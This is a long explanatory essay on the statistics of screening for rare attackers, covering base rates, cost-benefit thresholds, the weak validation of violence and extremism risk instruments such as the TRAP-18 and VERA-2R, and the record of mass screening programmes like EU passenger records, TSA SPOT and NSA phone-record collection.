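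Human reviewers are not independent if they see each other's conclusions. The National Research Council notes that polygraph examiners who know how a colleague scored a chart will agree more often, but that their combined judgment will probably be less accurate. Sageman found a similar weakness in the American terrorist watchlist. Officials at the Terrorist Screening Center review each nomination but usually have no direct knowledge of the information behind it. Between 2008 and 2017 they added 1,137,254 people and rejected 16,987 nominations. Even if every rejected person was harmless, passing a review that accepts more than 98 per cent of nominations raises the odds of guilt by less than 2 per cent.

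Doctors get more from repeated testing because they can follow a cheap test with a different and better one. A woman whose mammogram looks suspicious may have a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines the tissue. The Council found no comparable test to follow the polygraph, and no serious research on combining it with other screening methods. The usual follow-up is a detailed investigation, which costs far more than another test but can turn up independent evidence that a second questionnaire could not, such as explosives in a flat.

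Requiring several positive results also means missing more terrorists. If four independent tests each caught 99 per cent of terrorists, 96 per cent would test positive on all four. If each test caught 80 per cent, only 41 per cent would.

### Starting with a higher-risk group

A screener can also raise the odds before the test by examining only a higher-risk group. Choosing the group works like a test, with its own likelihood ratio. Suppose worried colleagues report 1 person in 1,000, and half of all future attackers are among those reported. Someone in this group is then about 500 times as likely to be a future attacker as someone in the general population. At Sageman's rate, odds of 1 to 33 million become about 1 to 67,000. One positive result on the 99 per cent test then raises them to about 1 to 670.

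This is far better than 1 to 337,000, though most of the people flagged are still harmless. The other half of the attackers never take the test, because nobody reported them. The screener also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If colleagues reported a man because he had made threats, a test that gives points for threats adds little to the report.

Choosing a group by religion gives a much worse ratio of false positives to terrorists caught. The Intercept describes Sageman's example of a sweep through the 25 million Muslims in the West, using a profile that catches all 22 new terrorists a year and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The police would arrest 250,000 harmless people, or more than 11,000 for each terrorist. They would also miss every attacker who was not a Muslim.

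A smaller group does not always have a higher base rate. In 2002 a commission under William Webster, a former director of the FBI, recommended polygraph tests only for staff who could do the most damage, and said this would minimise the risk of false positives. The National Research Council disagreed. Testing fewer people produces fewer false positives in total, but each positive result is just as likely to be wrong unless the chosen staff are more likely to be spies. Access to dangerous secrets is a good reason to look harder at the people who have it, because a spy among them could do more harm, but it is not evidence that any of them is a spy.

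Some groups have a much higher base rate. The Council gives the example of detainees captured in Afghanistan in late 2001, a sizable proportion of whom may have belonged to al-Qaeda. Interrogators could also ask them about training camps that few outsiders knew about, which may have made the test more accurate. An employer screening its own staff has neither a high base rate nor this kind of inside knowledge to ask about.

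### When a positive result justifies acting

A low chance of guilt does not always mean that a screener should do nothing. People evacuate buildings for fire alarms that are usually false, because leaving costs little and staying could cost everything. The same reasoning gives a rule for screening. If p is the chance that a flagged person is a real case, act when:

p × harm × chance that the action prevents it > (1 − p) × cost to an innocent person

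An action is worth taking when the odds that a person is guilty exceed the harm it would do to an innocent person divided by the harm it would prevent if the person were guilty. The harm prevented is an average, based on what guilty people would do if nobody intervened, including those who would fail or give up. An action that would do little harm to an innocent person can therefore be worth taking even when the odds of guilt are very low.

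After one positive result on the 99 per cent test, the odds are 1 real case to 337,000 innocent people. Suppose that each attack would kill 1,000 people, that each victim would lose 40 years of life, and that the action has a 10 per cent chance of preventing the attack. Acting on one real case then saves an average of 4,000 years of life, or about four days for each innocent person. The rule would therefore allow an extra bag search or an hour of questions, but not a month in detention.

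A reader named Tom made a similar point in reply to Schneier's post. He argued that airports already search every passenger, so a test that picked out 5 per cent for a thorough search and let the rest through would be an improvement, even if nearly everyone it picked was harmless. This argument supports searching people who test positive, but not arresting them. Other readers doubted that the other 95 per cent would be left alone. One thought that innocent people would grow more anxious each time they were picked, and so be more likely to be picked again.

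The rule also helps set the threshold. The National Research Council notes that a threshold that flags more people makes more sense when false positives do little harm, and that rejecting an applicant usually does less harm than suspending a trained employee. Turning away a nuclear physicist, who has trained for years and is hard to replace, does more harm than turning away someone applying to be a baggage screener.

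The argument that a large enough catastrophe justifies any number of false positives rests on guesses, and many people would also reject it on moral grounds. Its arithmetic is correct, because for any p above zero, some harm is large enough to satisfy the rule. If each real case would kill a million people instead of 1,000, the acceptable loss for each innocent person rises from four days to almost 12 years. On that basis, the state could imprison a million harmless people to hold three terrorists.

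Very few would-be killers could kill a million people. If only 1 real case in 10,000 could do so, and the others would kill hardly anyone, the average harm falls to about 100 deaths and the acceptable loss of time to about ten hours. If the action also has a 1 per cent chance of working instead of 10 per cent, the acceptable loss falls to one hour. Nobody knows either figure well enough to choose between an hour and 12 years. The base rate is just as uncertain, and it usually falls as the imagined catastrophe gets larger, since fewer people want to cause it. If 1 person in a billion wants to kill everyone, the 99 per cent test produces about 10 million false positives for each such person.

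The National Research Council advised against using a formal cost-benefit calculation to decide on polygraph screening. It thought the evidence was too weak to provide the numbers, and saw no scientific way to compare damaged morale with a slightly better chance of catching a spy. An informal version of the calculation is still useful, because anyone who proposes an action has to state their assumptions.

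The chance that an action works also depends on how many people are flagged. If investigators can examine 1,000 people properly and a test flags 337,000 for each terrorist, they will probably never reach the terrorist. Sageman warns that pursuing false positives takes resources away from real threats. Authorities can fail even when they have the right name. Sageman (2015), *Declaration of Marc Sageman in Opposition to Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment*, cites Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, whose father had denounced him to American officials before he tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his underwear. The FBI had interviewed Tamerlan Tsarnaev as a terrorist suspect before he bombed the Boston Marathon.

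The harm done by false positives matters even when a false negative means missing a killer. As an article in UnHerd points out, false positives are far more common, so the harm adds up. They can also weaken security. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers in effect suspended, sometimes for years, and devastated morale. The National Research Council feared that agencies would lose essential staff in this way. A laboratory that wrongly dismisses the people who develop vaccines could make a catastrophic epidemic deadlier. In such cases, a larger catastrophe increases both the harm done by a false positive and the benefit of catching an attacker.

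## Checking whether a test can tell future attackers from others

To find out how accurate a real test is, researchers score a group of people, wait to see who becomes violent, and check whether those people had scored higher than the rest. They can't do this for mass killers because they would have to follow tens of millions of people for a year to see one attacker. Instead, they study more common kinds of violence, or score known terrorists as they were before they attacked.

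### Predicting ordinary violence

Most of the evidence comes from offenders and psychiatric patients. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers have developed more than 400 instruments for assessing the risk of violence and offending. Some, called "actuarial" instruments, turn facts such as age and past convictions into a score. Others use structured professional judgment, in which an expert works through a fixed list of factors and then judges the risk without adding up a score.

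Ogonah and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of 10,460 people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals in 12 countries. They found enough independent tests of four instruments to pool the results for violent reoffending. The AUC, which would be 0.5 for guessing, ranged from 0.64 for the Static-99, a scale designed for sexual offenders, to 0.72 for the H10, the part of the HCR-20 checklist that covers a person's history. The full HCR-20 reached 0.69.

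Only nine of the 50 studies reported sensitivity, specificity or predictive values. For violent reoffending, sensitivity ranged from 33 to 80 per cent and specificity from 55 to 85 per cent. Between 30 and 74 per cent of the flagged patients went on to be violent.

Those predictive values look respectable in large part because the base rate of violence was high. Even the best figures in the review, a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 85 per cent, give a likelihood ratio of only 5.3. With that ratio, a predictive value of 74 per cent is possible only if at least a third of the patients became violent. Suppose an instrument catches 70 per cent of violent people and wrongly flags 30 per cent of others. In a group where one person in five becomes violent, 37 per cent of the people it flags would become violent. At Sageman's rate of 3 terrorists per 100 million people, the same instrument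 would flag about 14 million harmless people for each terrorist it caught.

Fazel and colleagues published a larger review in 2012, covering 73 samples and 24,827 people. Of those judged at moderate or high risk of committing any offence, 52 per cent went on to offend, according to the National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*. For instruments that predict sexual offences, the figure was 23 per cent. The instruments were better at identifying low-risk people, but that is easier when most of the group will not offend anyway. The label "high risk" also has no fixed meaning. *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*, by Singh, Fazel and colleagues, notes that the actual rate of violence among people with this label is uncertain and that studies often omit it.

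Developers should also test an instrument's calibration, meaning whether about 20 per cent of the people assigned a 20 per cent risk become violent. Only one of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed reported calibration, although violence was common enough to test it. The instruments may also cover the wrong risk factors. *Risk assessment of terrorism* argues that many known risk factors for ordinary violence do not apply to terrorism, and that there is little evidence for any single factor to replace them.

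### What suicide research adds

Suicide is a useful comparison because it is also rare and people often hide their intention, but researchers have far more cases to learn from. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. All used machine learning, in which a computer searches the records for combinations of factors that go with the outcome. The AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, so some of these models separated these cases from other people much better than the violence instruments separated theirs. Specificity was between 91 and 95 per cent, and sensitivity between 45 and 82 per cent.

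Even so, only 6 to 17 per cent of the people flagged went on to harm or kill themselves. Spittal and colleagues then calculated how well a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the average they found, would perform in different populations.

| Population | Outcome | Base rate over one year | Share of flagged people who are real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | Suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
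| Patients discharged after self-harm | Suicide | 2% | 17% |
| Patients discharged after self-harm | Further self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Suicide in the general population is about 3,000 times as common as new jihadist terrorism was in Sageman's count. At his rate, a test with a likelihood ratio of 10 would produce about 3.3 million false positives for each terrorist it correctly flagged.

The review also explains why some published models look so much better than this. In a case-control study, researchers collect known cases and controls, often in equal numbers, which sets the base rate at around 50 per cent. One American study used the emergency department records of 600 children, 47 per cent of whom had harmed themselves. Its model had a likelihood ratio of about 10, and 90 per cent of the children it flagged were real cases. Another study in the review found a base rate of 1.4 per cent among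 women in hospital for mental health treatment. At that base rate, about 13 per cent of the patients flagged by the same model would be real cases.

Spittal and colleagues concluded that the models are too inaccurate to use in screening for suicide risk or deciding who gets treatment. They recommend that hospitals assess the needs of every patient who has harmed themselves, offer them all aftercare, and treat the risk factors that can change. But Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, say the role of these models is still debated. American bodies also differ on simpler screening. The Joint Commission recommends asking all behavioural health patients over 12 about suicidal thoughts, while the Preventive Services Task Force does not recommend screening in primary care.

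Hospitals can avoid prediction because they already know who their patients are and because an offer of help does little harm. Someone searching a whole country for a mass killer has neither advantage. The suicide research also gives less reason to expect that more data will solve the problem, since models trained on a quarter of a million cases still could not overcome a low base rate.

### Applying a group's record to one person

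Suppose that 100 released prisoners have the same score and 40 of them reoffend. Each prisoner's risk was not necessarily 40 per cent, because the 40 may have differed from the other 60 in ways that the score missed. The figure may then be wrong for all 100. Clemmow and colleagues report an argument by Hart and colleagues that actuarial methods give reasonably reliable estimates for groups but not for individuals. Fazel and colleagues took a similar view of the instruments in their 2012 review. National Elf Service's *Review finds insufficient evidence base* quotes them as saying that the instruments can "roughly classify individuals at the group level" but cannot safely determine one person's prognosis.

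Defenders of group estimates reply that any probability for one person must come from a group. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation carries a 2 per cent risk of death is relying on what happened to earlier patients. A parole board that ignores the 40 per cent figure still has to decide, and will probably fall back on the cases its members remember. On this view the figure is a starting point, which the board should adjust if it knows something relevant that the score leaves out, such as an accident that has paralysed the prisoner.

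The reply is convincing for anyone who has to set a policy, because the group rate predicts how many mistakes the policy will cause. It is less convincing as a reason to lock up a particular person, because a court may reasonably want evidence about that person too. The argument barely applies to terrorism, because nobody has followed a large group of people with the same extremism score, so there is no reliable group rate.

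### The TRAP-18

The best-known instruments for assessing extremism all use structured professional judgment. The most studied is the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18). Its main developer, the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy, designed it for lone actors who have already come to someone's attention.

Ten of its 18 items are distal characteristics, which tend to appear early and last a long time. They are a personal grievance joined to moral outrage, an ideology that frames it, failure to join an extremist group, dependence on an online community, blocked career goals, changes in thinking and emotion, failure to form a lasting intimate relationship, mental disorder, creativity or innovation, and a history of criminal violence. The other eight are proximal warning behaviours, which suggest that an attack may be close: preparing for one, fixation on a person or cause,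 identification with warriors or earlier attackers, a first experiment with violence, a burst of activity, leakage of intent to a third party, a belief that violence is the only option left, and a direct threat. Meloy and colleagues ordered the events in the lives of 125 lone-actor terrorists and found that most of the distal characteristics came before the warning behaviours.

Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, found four studies that compared the total scores of people who committed extremist violence with those of people who did not. Two did not report an AUC, but their results can be converted into approximate AUCs if the scores follow a bell curve.

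| People scored | Number | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Islamist terrorists in Germany, comparing attackers with other convicts | 80 | 0.88 |
| American "sovereign citizens", who reject the government's authority | 58 | about 0.89 |
| Homeless people with severe mental illness, two of whom committed extremist violence | 44 | 1.00 |
| Extremists of various ideologies | 56 | about 0.62 |

The combined result is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.87, far above the HCR-20's 0.69. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues find this suspicious. Instruments with decades of research behind them perform much worse, and small samples of people whose history is already known can easily make a test look more accurate than it is. The four results also differ by more than chance would explain.

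The four studies tested whether the TRAP-18 can pick out the violent members of a group that had already drawn attention, which is what Meloy intended it for. None of them included the general public, so they provide little evidence of how often ordinary people with a grievance and a blocked career would also score highly.

Missing information is another problem. Brugh and colleagues applied the TRAP-18 to 77 lone actors using public sources and could not score half of the items for the average case. European cases had more gaps than American ones, so using the instrument led to fewer recommendations for active monitoring among them, although everyone in the sample had taken part in an attack or belonged to a terrorist group. Almost all TRAP-18 studies rely on public sources. A police team with access to private messages might do better, or might have the same gaps before an attack, when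 no journalist has yet looked into the person's life.

### The VERA-2R and the ERG22+

The revised second version of the Violent Extremism Risk Assessment (VERA-2R) has 34 main factors and 11 additional indicators, which Belton and Cherney (2024) list in *Testing the application of violent extremism risk assessment*. The main factors include a commitment to an ideology that justifies violence, contact with extremists, an expressed intention to attack, and military training. Six of them are protective, such as family support for non-violence. The assessor rates each factor low, moderate or high, then makes an overall judgment without calculating a total. Australian authorities use the results in decisions including whether to keep terrorist offenders in detention after their sentences end.

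Belton and Cherney applied the VERA-2R to 50 Australian extremists, 88 per cent of them Islamist or jihadist. They compared 37 people who had attempted, planned or carried out violence with 13 who had done things like raise money or share propaganda. After a three-day official course, the two researchers rated every case without seeing each other's ratings. Their agreement was good, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though it fell to 0.45 for "susceptibility to influence". The ratings showed some differences between violent and non-violent extremists, but the instrument's predictive validity was low.

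This result is worse than it sounds, because the VERA-2R had an easier task here than real prediction. Belton and Cherney counted people as violent if they had made concrete plans for an attack, and the VERA-2R includes items on planning an attack and choosing a target, so some of its items measured the outcome it was supposed to predict.

The Australian government also commissioned a more demanding study from the Australian National University, Corner and Taylor's *Testing the Reliability, Validity and Equity of Terrorism Risk Assessment Instruments*. Corner and Taylor collected 60 anonymous case summaries, each one to four pages long, about violent extremists, non-violent extremists, members of non-political groups and people with no such history. Their team wrote 35 of these, researchers in London and Canada supplied 14, and Australian state and territory agencies supplied 11 from their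 own files. The summaries left out any violent act so that the 30 assessors would not know how each case had ended. The assessors were novices, terrorism experts and people trained in the instruments.

Assessors using the VERA-2R correctly rated 60 per cent of the violent extremists as high risk and 64 per cent of the others as low risk, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7. The AUC was 0.60, with an uncertainty range that included 0.5, the value expected from guessing. Agreement between assessors was only 0.24, and trained assessors were not significantly more accurate than novices.

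The gap between 0.24 and 0.86 probably comes less from the instrument than from how people used it. Belton and Cherney chose the cases with the best records, an average of 29 sources each, and checked the scoring rules with VERA-2R trainers. The assessors in the university study had a few pages per case and about three and a half hours for four cases. This may still be a fair test of the VERA-2R, because the trained assessors said that real cases often come with even less information.

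Corner and Taylor also tested Radar, an Australian instrument for judging whether someone is becoming radicalised. Its initial screening stage did this well, with an AUC of 0.82, but the AUC fell to 0.67 for violent extremism. The assessors seem to have relied more on their own knowledge than on Radar's questions, so the good result may be due to that knowledge.

Britain's prison and probation service uses the Extremism Risk Guidance, or ERG22+, which has 22 factors covering a person's engagement with extremism, intent and capability. Researchers have tested its consistency, but no published study has tested whether it can tell attackers from others. Two experienced researchers who rated 50 offenders, most of them Islamist, reached an agreement of 0.93. When 33 ordinary practitioners rated two cases, agreement fell to 0.47 for one and 0.59 for the other. Another study, of 171 Islamist offenders,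 found that the factors did not group together as they do in the instrument's design. Neither study had a comparison group of non-extremists. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues suggest that the prison service could learn more by checking which people it assessed later committed extremist offences, although only about 3 per cent of violent extremists are likely to reoffend in this way.

### What the instruments are good for

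Supporters of these instruments can point out that well-trained raters show good agreement and that attackers score higher than other extremists on the TRAP-18. They can also argue that critics are wrong to judge the instruments by how well they predict attacks. Under the VERA-2R's manual, assessors should not turn its factors into a numerical score, and investigators can use the TRAP-18 to decide which cases to look at first. Corner and Taylor accept that an instrument with weak predictive validity may still help people plan how to manage a case, but their study did not test this.

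Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues also think it would be wrong to discard the instruments. They argue that a century of criminology shows that structured assessments do better than unaided judgment. When a man's violent opinions are taking up all of an assessor's attention, a checklist can remind the assessor to ask about a less striking but important fact, such as whether he has begun to buy weapons.

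But setting priorities also involves prediction. If an office can investigate only 10 of its 100 cases this month, the instrument helps only if dangerous people are more likely than others to be among the ten it ranks first. With an AUC close to 0.5, the office would do about as well choosing cases at random. Prioritising does change the consequences of a mistake, since a wrongly prioritised person gets an extra interview and the other 90 cases stay on file.

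There is little evidence to support any use of these instruments. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues found 20 studies of six instruments, and none met their standard for a robust design. None of the studies tested whether the assessors' final judgments were right, although the purpose of structured professional judgment is to reach such judgments. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues came to much the same conclusion as a 2016 review, which had found no good reason to recommend one instrument over another.

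An instrument built around political extremists may also fail to identify other mass killers. Egan and colleagues scored 182 attackers using the Identifying Vulnerable People guidance, a British checklist. School shooters averaged 15 points, compared with 21 for Islamists and 25 for right-wing extremists. A killer driven by private hatred rather than a cause could therefore look less dangerous than an ordinary militant.

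### What attackers share with everyone else

None of these studies includes the general public, who would make up nearly everyone in a mass screen. Clemmow and colleagues partly filled this gap by comparing 125 lone-actor terrorists with the 2,108 members of the public in their survey. The terrorists had planned or carried out attacks in the United States, Europe or Australia between 1990 and 2015. Three people coded each case from court records, news reports and similar sources. The members of the public were aged 18 to 50, lived in Britain, the United States or western Europe, and belonged to an online panel that pays people to take part in research.

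The 706 people who answered the sensitive questions directly reported a surprising number of supposed warning signs. The last column of this table shows how many harmless people would have each sign for every terrorist, given Sageman's rate and the generous assumption that all terrorists have it.

| Sign | Share of the public | Harmless people per terrorist |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged with an extremist group's propaganda | 19.6% | 6.5 million |
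| Expressed a desire to hurt others | 12.8% | 4.3 million |
| Interacted with extremists online | 10.9% | 3.6 million |
| Had access to a stockpile of weapons | 3.3% | 1.1 million |

The terrorists were more likely than the public to have a criminal conviction, a history of substance abuse, military experience, a diagnosed mental disorder or low self-control. They were also more likely to have lost a job recently or to have become increasingly angry. On average they showed 2.7 of the sensitive signs of exposure to extremism, compared with 0.7 for the public. But members of the public were more likely to report many other troubles, including bullying, chronic stress, money problems and a death in the family. They reported an average of 5.3 of the recent stresses that were not especially sensitive to ask about, while the terrorists had an average of 3.2.

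The survey does not show that terrorists lead easier lives than the public, because members of the public described their own experiences, while researchers relied on other people's accounts of the terrorists. News reports, for example, are unlikely to mention that an attacker once had a promise broken. The terrorists' higher rates of criminal conviction are harder to attribute to this difference in sources, because court records are fairly complete. The public sample was also not representative, and people who said they had wanted to hurt someone may have been remembering a single bad argument.

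Clemmow and colleagues concluded that no single factor predicts violent extremism, and that researchers should look at combinations. Combining factors helps somewhat. If wanting to hurt others and having access to a weapons stockpile were unrelated among the public, only about 0.4 per cent of people would report both. But even if every terrorist reported both, so would about 140,000 harmless people for each terrorist. The real figure would be higher, because the two signs probably go together to some extent and many attackers would lack one of them. Combinations are more useful when a threat assessment team already has a small number of cases and wants to know which ones are getting more serious.

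### How to read a validation study

Anyone who has to decide whether to trust a published test can ask a few questions about the study behind it.

- Did the researchers score people before they knew what would happen? In a prospective study they do. In a retrospective one they already know who attacked, and may read danger into behaviour that they would otherwise have ignored. None of the 20 studies that Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues reviewed was prospective, and they found no prospective study among several newer papers either.
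- Who was in the comparison group? It should resemble the people who will take the test in practice. Meloy and Gill compared 111 terrorists by whether their attacks had succeeded or the authorities had stopped them, which partly measures how good the police were. A study that includes only attackers cannot produce a false positive rate at all.
- How many attackers were there? A large total can hide a very small number of real cases. The TRAP-18's perfect AUC came from two attackers and 42 other people. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, catching both attackers is compatible with a true sensitivity of only 22 per cent, and clearing all 42 others is compatible with a false positive rate of 7 per cent.
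- Were the raters blind? They should not know how the case ended or what score another rater gave. Belton and Cherney hid their ratings from each other, but they were working from records that often included the outcome in court. Corner and Taylor hid the outcome, but let assessors discuss difficult points with each other.
- Did the developers run the study? They know the instrument best, but they have a reason to want it to succeed. A commercial publisher sells the TRAP-18, and its lead developer, who may receive royalties, is an author of most of the studies of it. Fazel and colleagues found that developers' own studies tend to report better predictions than independent ones. Earlier reviews had disagreed about this, as *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* notes.
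- Does the study report sensitivity and the false positive rate at a stated threshold, and not just an AUC? If it gives a predictive value, the reader should recalculate it for the base rate in the population that the screener will actually test.

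## Searching whole populations for unknown attackers

An assessor using an instrument such as the TRAP-18 must already know a lot about one person. Anyone searching a whole country has only the records people leave behind, such as flight bookings, phone calls or, for an AI company, conversations with a chatbot. An agency gathers records on everyone, and a computer compares them with a pattern or gives each person a score. Analysts look at the matches or the highest scores, discard most, and send the rest to police or border officers, who decide whether to question, search or arrest anyone.

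A screening programme can check names and passport numbers against a list of people the police already want, or it can look for people not on the list who behave like past offenders. Only the second method, pattern matching, can find an unknown attacker. Agencies often publish one set of results for both methods, so a programme that mostly catches known fugitives can seem good at finding unknown attackers.

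### Air passengers in the European Union

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send national authorities the booking record of every passenger who flies into or out of the EU. Countries can also choose to collect records for flights within the EU. These passenger name records (PNR) include the itinerary, contact details, means of payment and baggage. A special unit in each country receives them one or two days before departure and compares them with police databases and rules about suspicious travel.

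The European Commission's (2020) review of the system gives examples of these rules. One flags passengers who booked through a travel agency that traffickers are known to use, and another flags routes that are both longer and more expensive than an ordinary traveller would choose. Staff test new rules on old records before using them, and a person must review every match.

In 2019 the computers flagged 0.59 per cent of passengers, and reviewers referred 0.11 per cent of all passengers to the police or other authorities. The figures for 2018 were 0.25 and 0.04 per cent. In both years reviewers rejected more than four in five of the people flagged, in some cases because a passenger only shared a name with someone on a list. A referral means only that a passenger deserves a closer look. In some countries the units rarely learned what happened next, because the police cited confidentiality or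 data protection, or had not finished investigating.

Germany publishes more detailed figures. *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026) is the federal government's answer to questions from opposition members of parliament. The table combines it with two earlier answers, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union*.

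| Stage | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers (frequent flyers count more than once) | 125.7 million | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Database matches | 377,363 | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Pattern matches | 6,415 | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after human review | 68,856 | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Wanted people whom officers found | 9,800 | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Arrests | 1,484 | 1,525 | 1,556 |

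The share of matches that passed review seems to have risen from 18 per cent in 2023 to 42 per cent in 2024, but much of the rise may come from a new way of counting. The 2023 figure counts every match separately, while later figures count all matches for the same passenger and flight as one case. Many of the cases passed on were about wanted objects, not people, and the government has not evaluated the outcomes of those cases.

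The people in the last two rows were all on a police list before they booked. Officers had orders to arrest some of them, and to search, observe or turn back others. The figures are good evidence that passenger records help police catch people they are already looking for, but very little evidence on whether the records help them find anyone else. Patterns produced under 2 per cent of the 2025 cases, and the government gives no outcomes for those cases. Of the 83 patterns in use in October 2025, the border police had requested 53, customs 27, and the Federal Criminal Police Office, which investigates international terrorism, only three. Most are probably aimed at smuggling and border offences, which are common enough for officers to know what they look like.

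### What the Court of Justice required in 2022

A Belgian human rights group challenged the system, and the EU's highest court ruled on it in June 2022 (CJEU, *Ligue des droits humains*, 2022). The judges noted that at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 had been wrongly matched. They called the system a serious interference with privacy because it covers everyone who flies, whether or not there is any reason to suspect them. They upheld the directive, but only on a narrow reading.

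Under the ruling, the units may compare passengers only with databases of people and objects that the authorities are looking for. They may not mine other databases to build a profile of someone who merely intends to fly. The rules must take account of evidence in a passenger's favour as well as evidence against, and must not disadvantage people, even indirectly, because of characteristics such as religion or ethnic origin. Staff must revise the rules regularly to reduce false positives, review each match individually, and pass a match on only if they find grounds for reasonable suspicion.

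The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria, or the weight given to each, without human review. They reasoned that if nobody can work out why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewer cannot check the match properly and the passenger cannot challenge it in court.

*Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment* (2025), a statement by the EU's data protection board (EDPB), stresses that the system may serve only to fight terrorism and serious crime with some link to air travel. For flights within the EU, the court required countries to apply the system only to selected routes unless they face a genuine terrorist threat. Germany now deletes most records after six months and uses a risk assessment to select flights within the EU. By the end of 2025, its selection included every route into Germany from the rest of the EU, so this limit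 has had less effect there than it might seem.

### Watching passengers at American airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried to detect bad intentions by watching airport passengers under a programme called SPOT, which it introduced nationally in 2007. Pairs of officers observed people in the security queue, for less than 30 seconds each on average, and gave them points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Officers searched and talked to anyone with enough points, which took about 13 minutes, and could call the police if the person scored further points. By 2012 about 3,000 officers were doing this at 176 airports, and the programme had cost about $900 million.

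*Aviation Security* (2013), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined two years of results from 49 airports. The officers picked out about 61,000 passengers and referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6 per cent of those picked out. The TSA's database listed reasons for arrest such as false documents, drugs, undeclared cash and outstanding warrants, but had no category for terrorism. Air marshals forwarded 50 to 60 cases to other agencies to check for terrorist links, but the TSA rarely if ever heard what those agencies found.

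The programme may also have missed people it was meant to catch. An earlier audit, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010), found that at least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had together passed through airports with SPOT officers at least 23 times. Nobody knows whether an officer was watching them or if they looked nervous.

The scientific support for the programme was weak. GAO looked at four reviews covering more than 400 studies, which found that people who try to spot liars from their behaviour are right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a study by the Department of Homeland Security, SPOT found far more "high-risk" passengers than random selection did. But the officers knew which passengers had been selected at random and may have searched them less carefully. Those passengers also started with few or no points, so they were less likely to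 reach the total at which officers called the police, and an arrest required that call. When GAO reanalysed the data, 20 of the 41 signs were more common among passengers who were not high-risk on at least one measure, though it warned that the records were unreliable.

The Department replied that much of the research was not about airports, and that SPOT was one of several layers of security. GAO answered that the research included high-stakes settings, such as police interviews with a murder suspect. A layer that worked only slightly better than chance might be worth having if it were cheap, but SPOT cost about $200 million a year. The TSA later cut SPOT's funding and shortened the list of signs. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found valid evidence for only 8 of the 36 signs on the new list. Of the 178 sources the TSA cited in support, 137 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces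 and screenshots of medical websites.

### Quiet Skies

Another TSA programme, Quiet Skies, used travel records to pick out passengers who were not on any terrorist watchlist. Air marshals then followed some of them through airports and onto flights, noting whether they fidgeted or slept. The Boston Globe revealed the programme in July 2018. The TSA told Congress that marshals had watched about 5,000 Americans over several months that year and found none who needed further scrutiny. In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the TSA had not set up adequate measures of whether the programme worked.

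Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ended Quiet Skies in June 2025. She said it had cost about $200 million a year without stopping a single attack, and accused the previous administration of using it for political purposes. The lack of foiled attacks is weak evidence by itself that the program didn't work, because so few people try to attack aircraft that even an excellent screen might go years without stopping an attack. The 5,000 fruitless cases are better evidence, although they cover only a few months.

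### American phone records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records contained the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. Analysts started from a number they had reason to connect with terrorism, then looked at its contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If each person has 75 contacts whom nobody else in the chain shares, a three-step search from one suspect screens more than 420,000 people.

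The FBI checked what the NSA's tips had led to, and the inspectors general of five agencies described the results in a 2009 report that stayed secret until 2015. The FBI found that 1.2 per cent of the tips from 2001 to 2004 had made a significant contribution, such as helping to identify a terrorist or recruit an informant. None of the tips in a later sample, which ran to January 2006, had done so.

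In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. The programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Two of the board's five members disagreed with its call to end the programme. They argued that the programme let analysts check quickly whether a foreign plot had contacts in the United States, and that it was also useful to learn that a plot had none.

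Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 and left the records with the phone companies, where the NSA could still search them. The NSA shut down this version of the programme in 2019. The board reviewed it in 2020 and found that it had cost $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two of these gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one of the two led to an investigation.

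### Too few attackers to learn from

IBM engineer Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that pattern searches for terrorists would inevitably work poorly. Companies can predict who will respond to an advertisement because they have data on many thousands of past responses. Major terrorist attacks are rare, and each is planned and carried out differently. A model trained on the few past cases would learn details of those plots, such as an interest in flying lessons, that the next attackers might not share.

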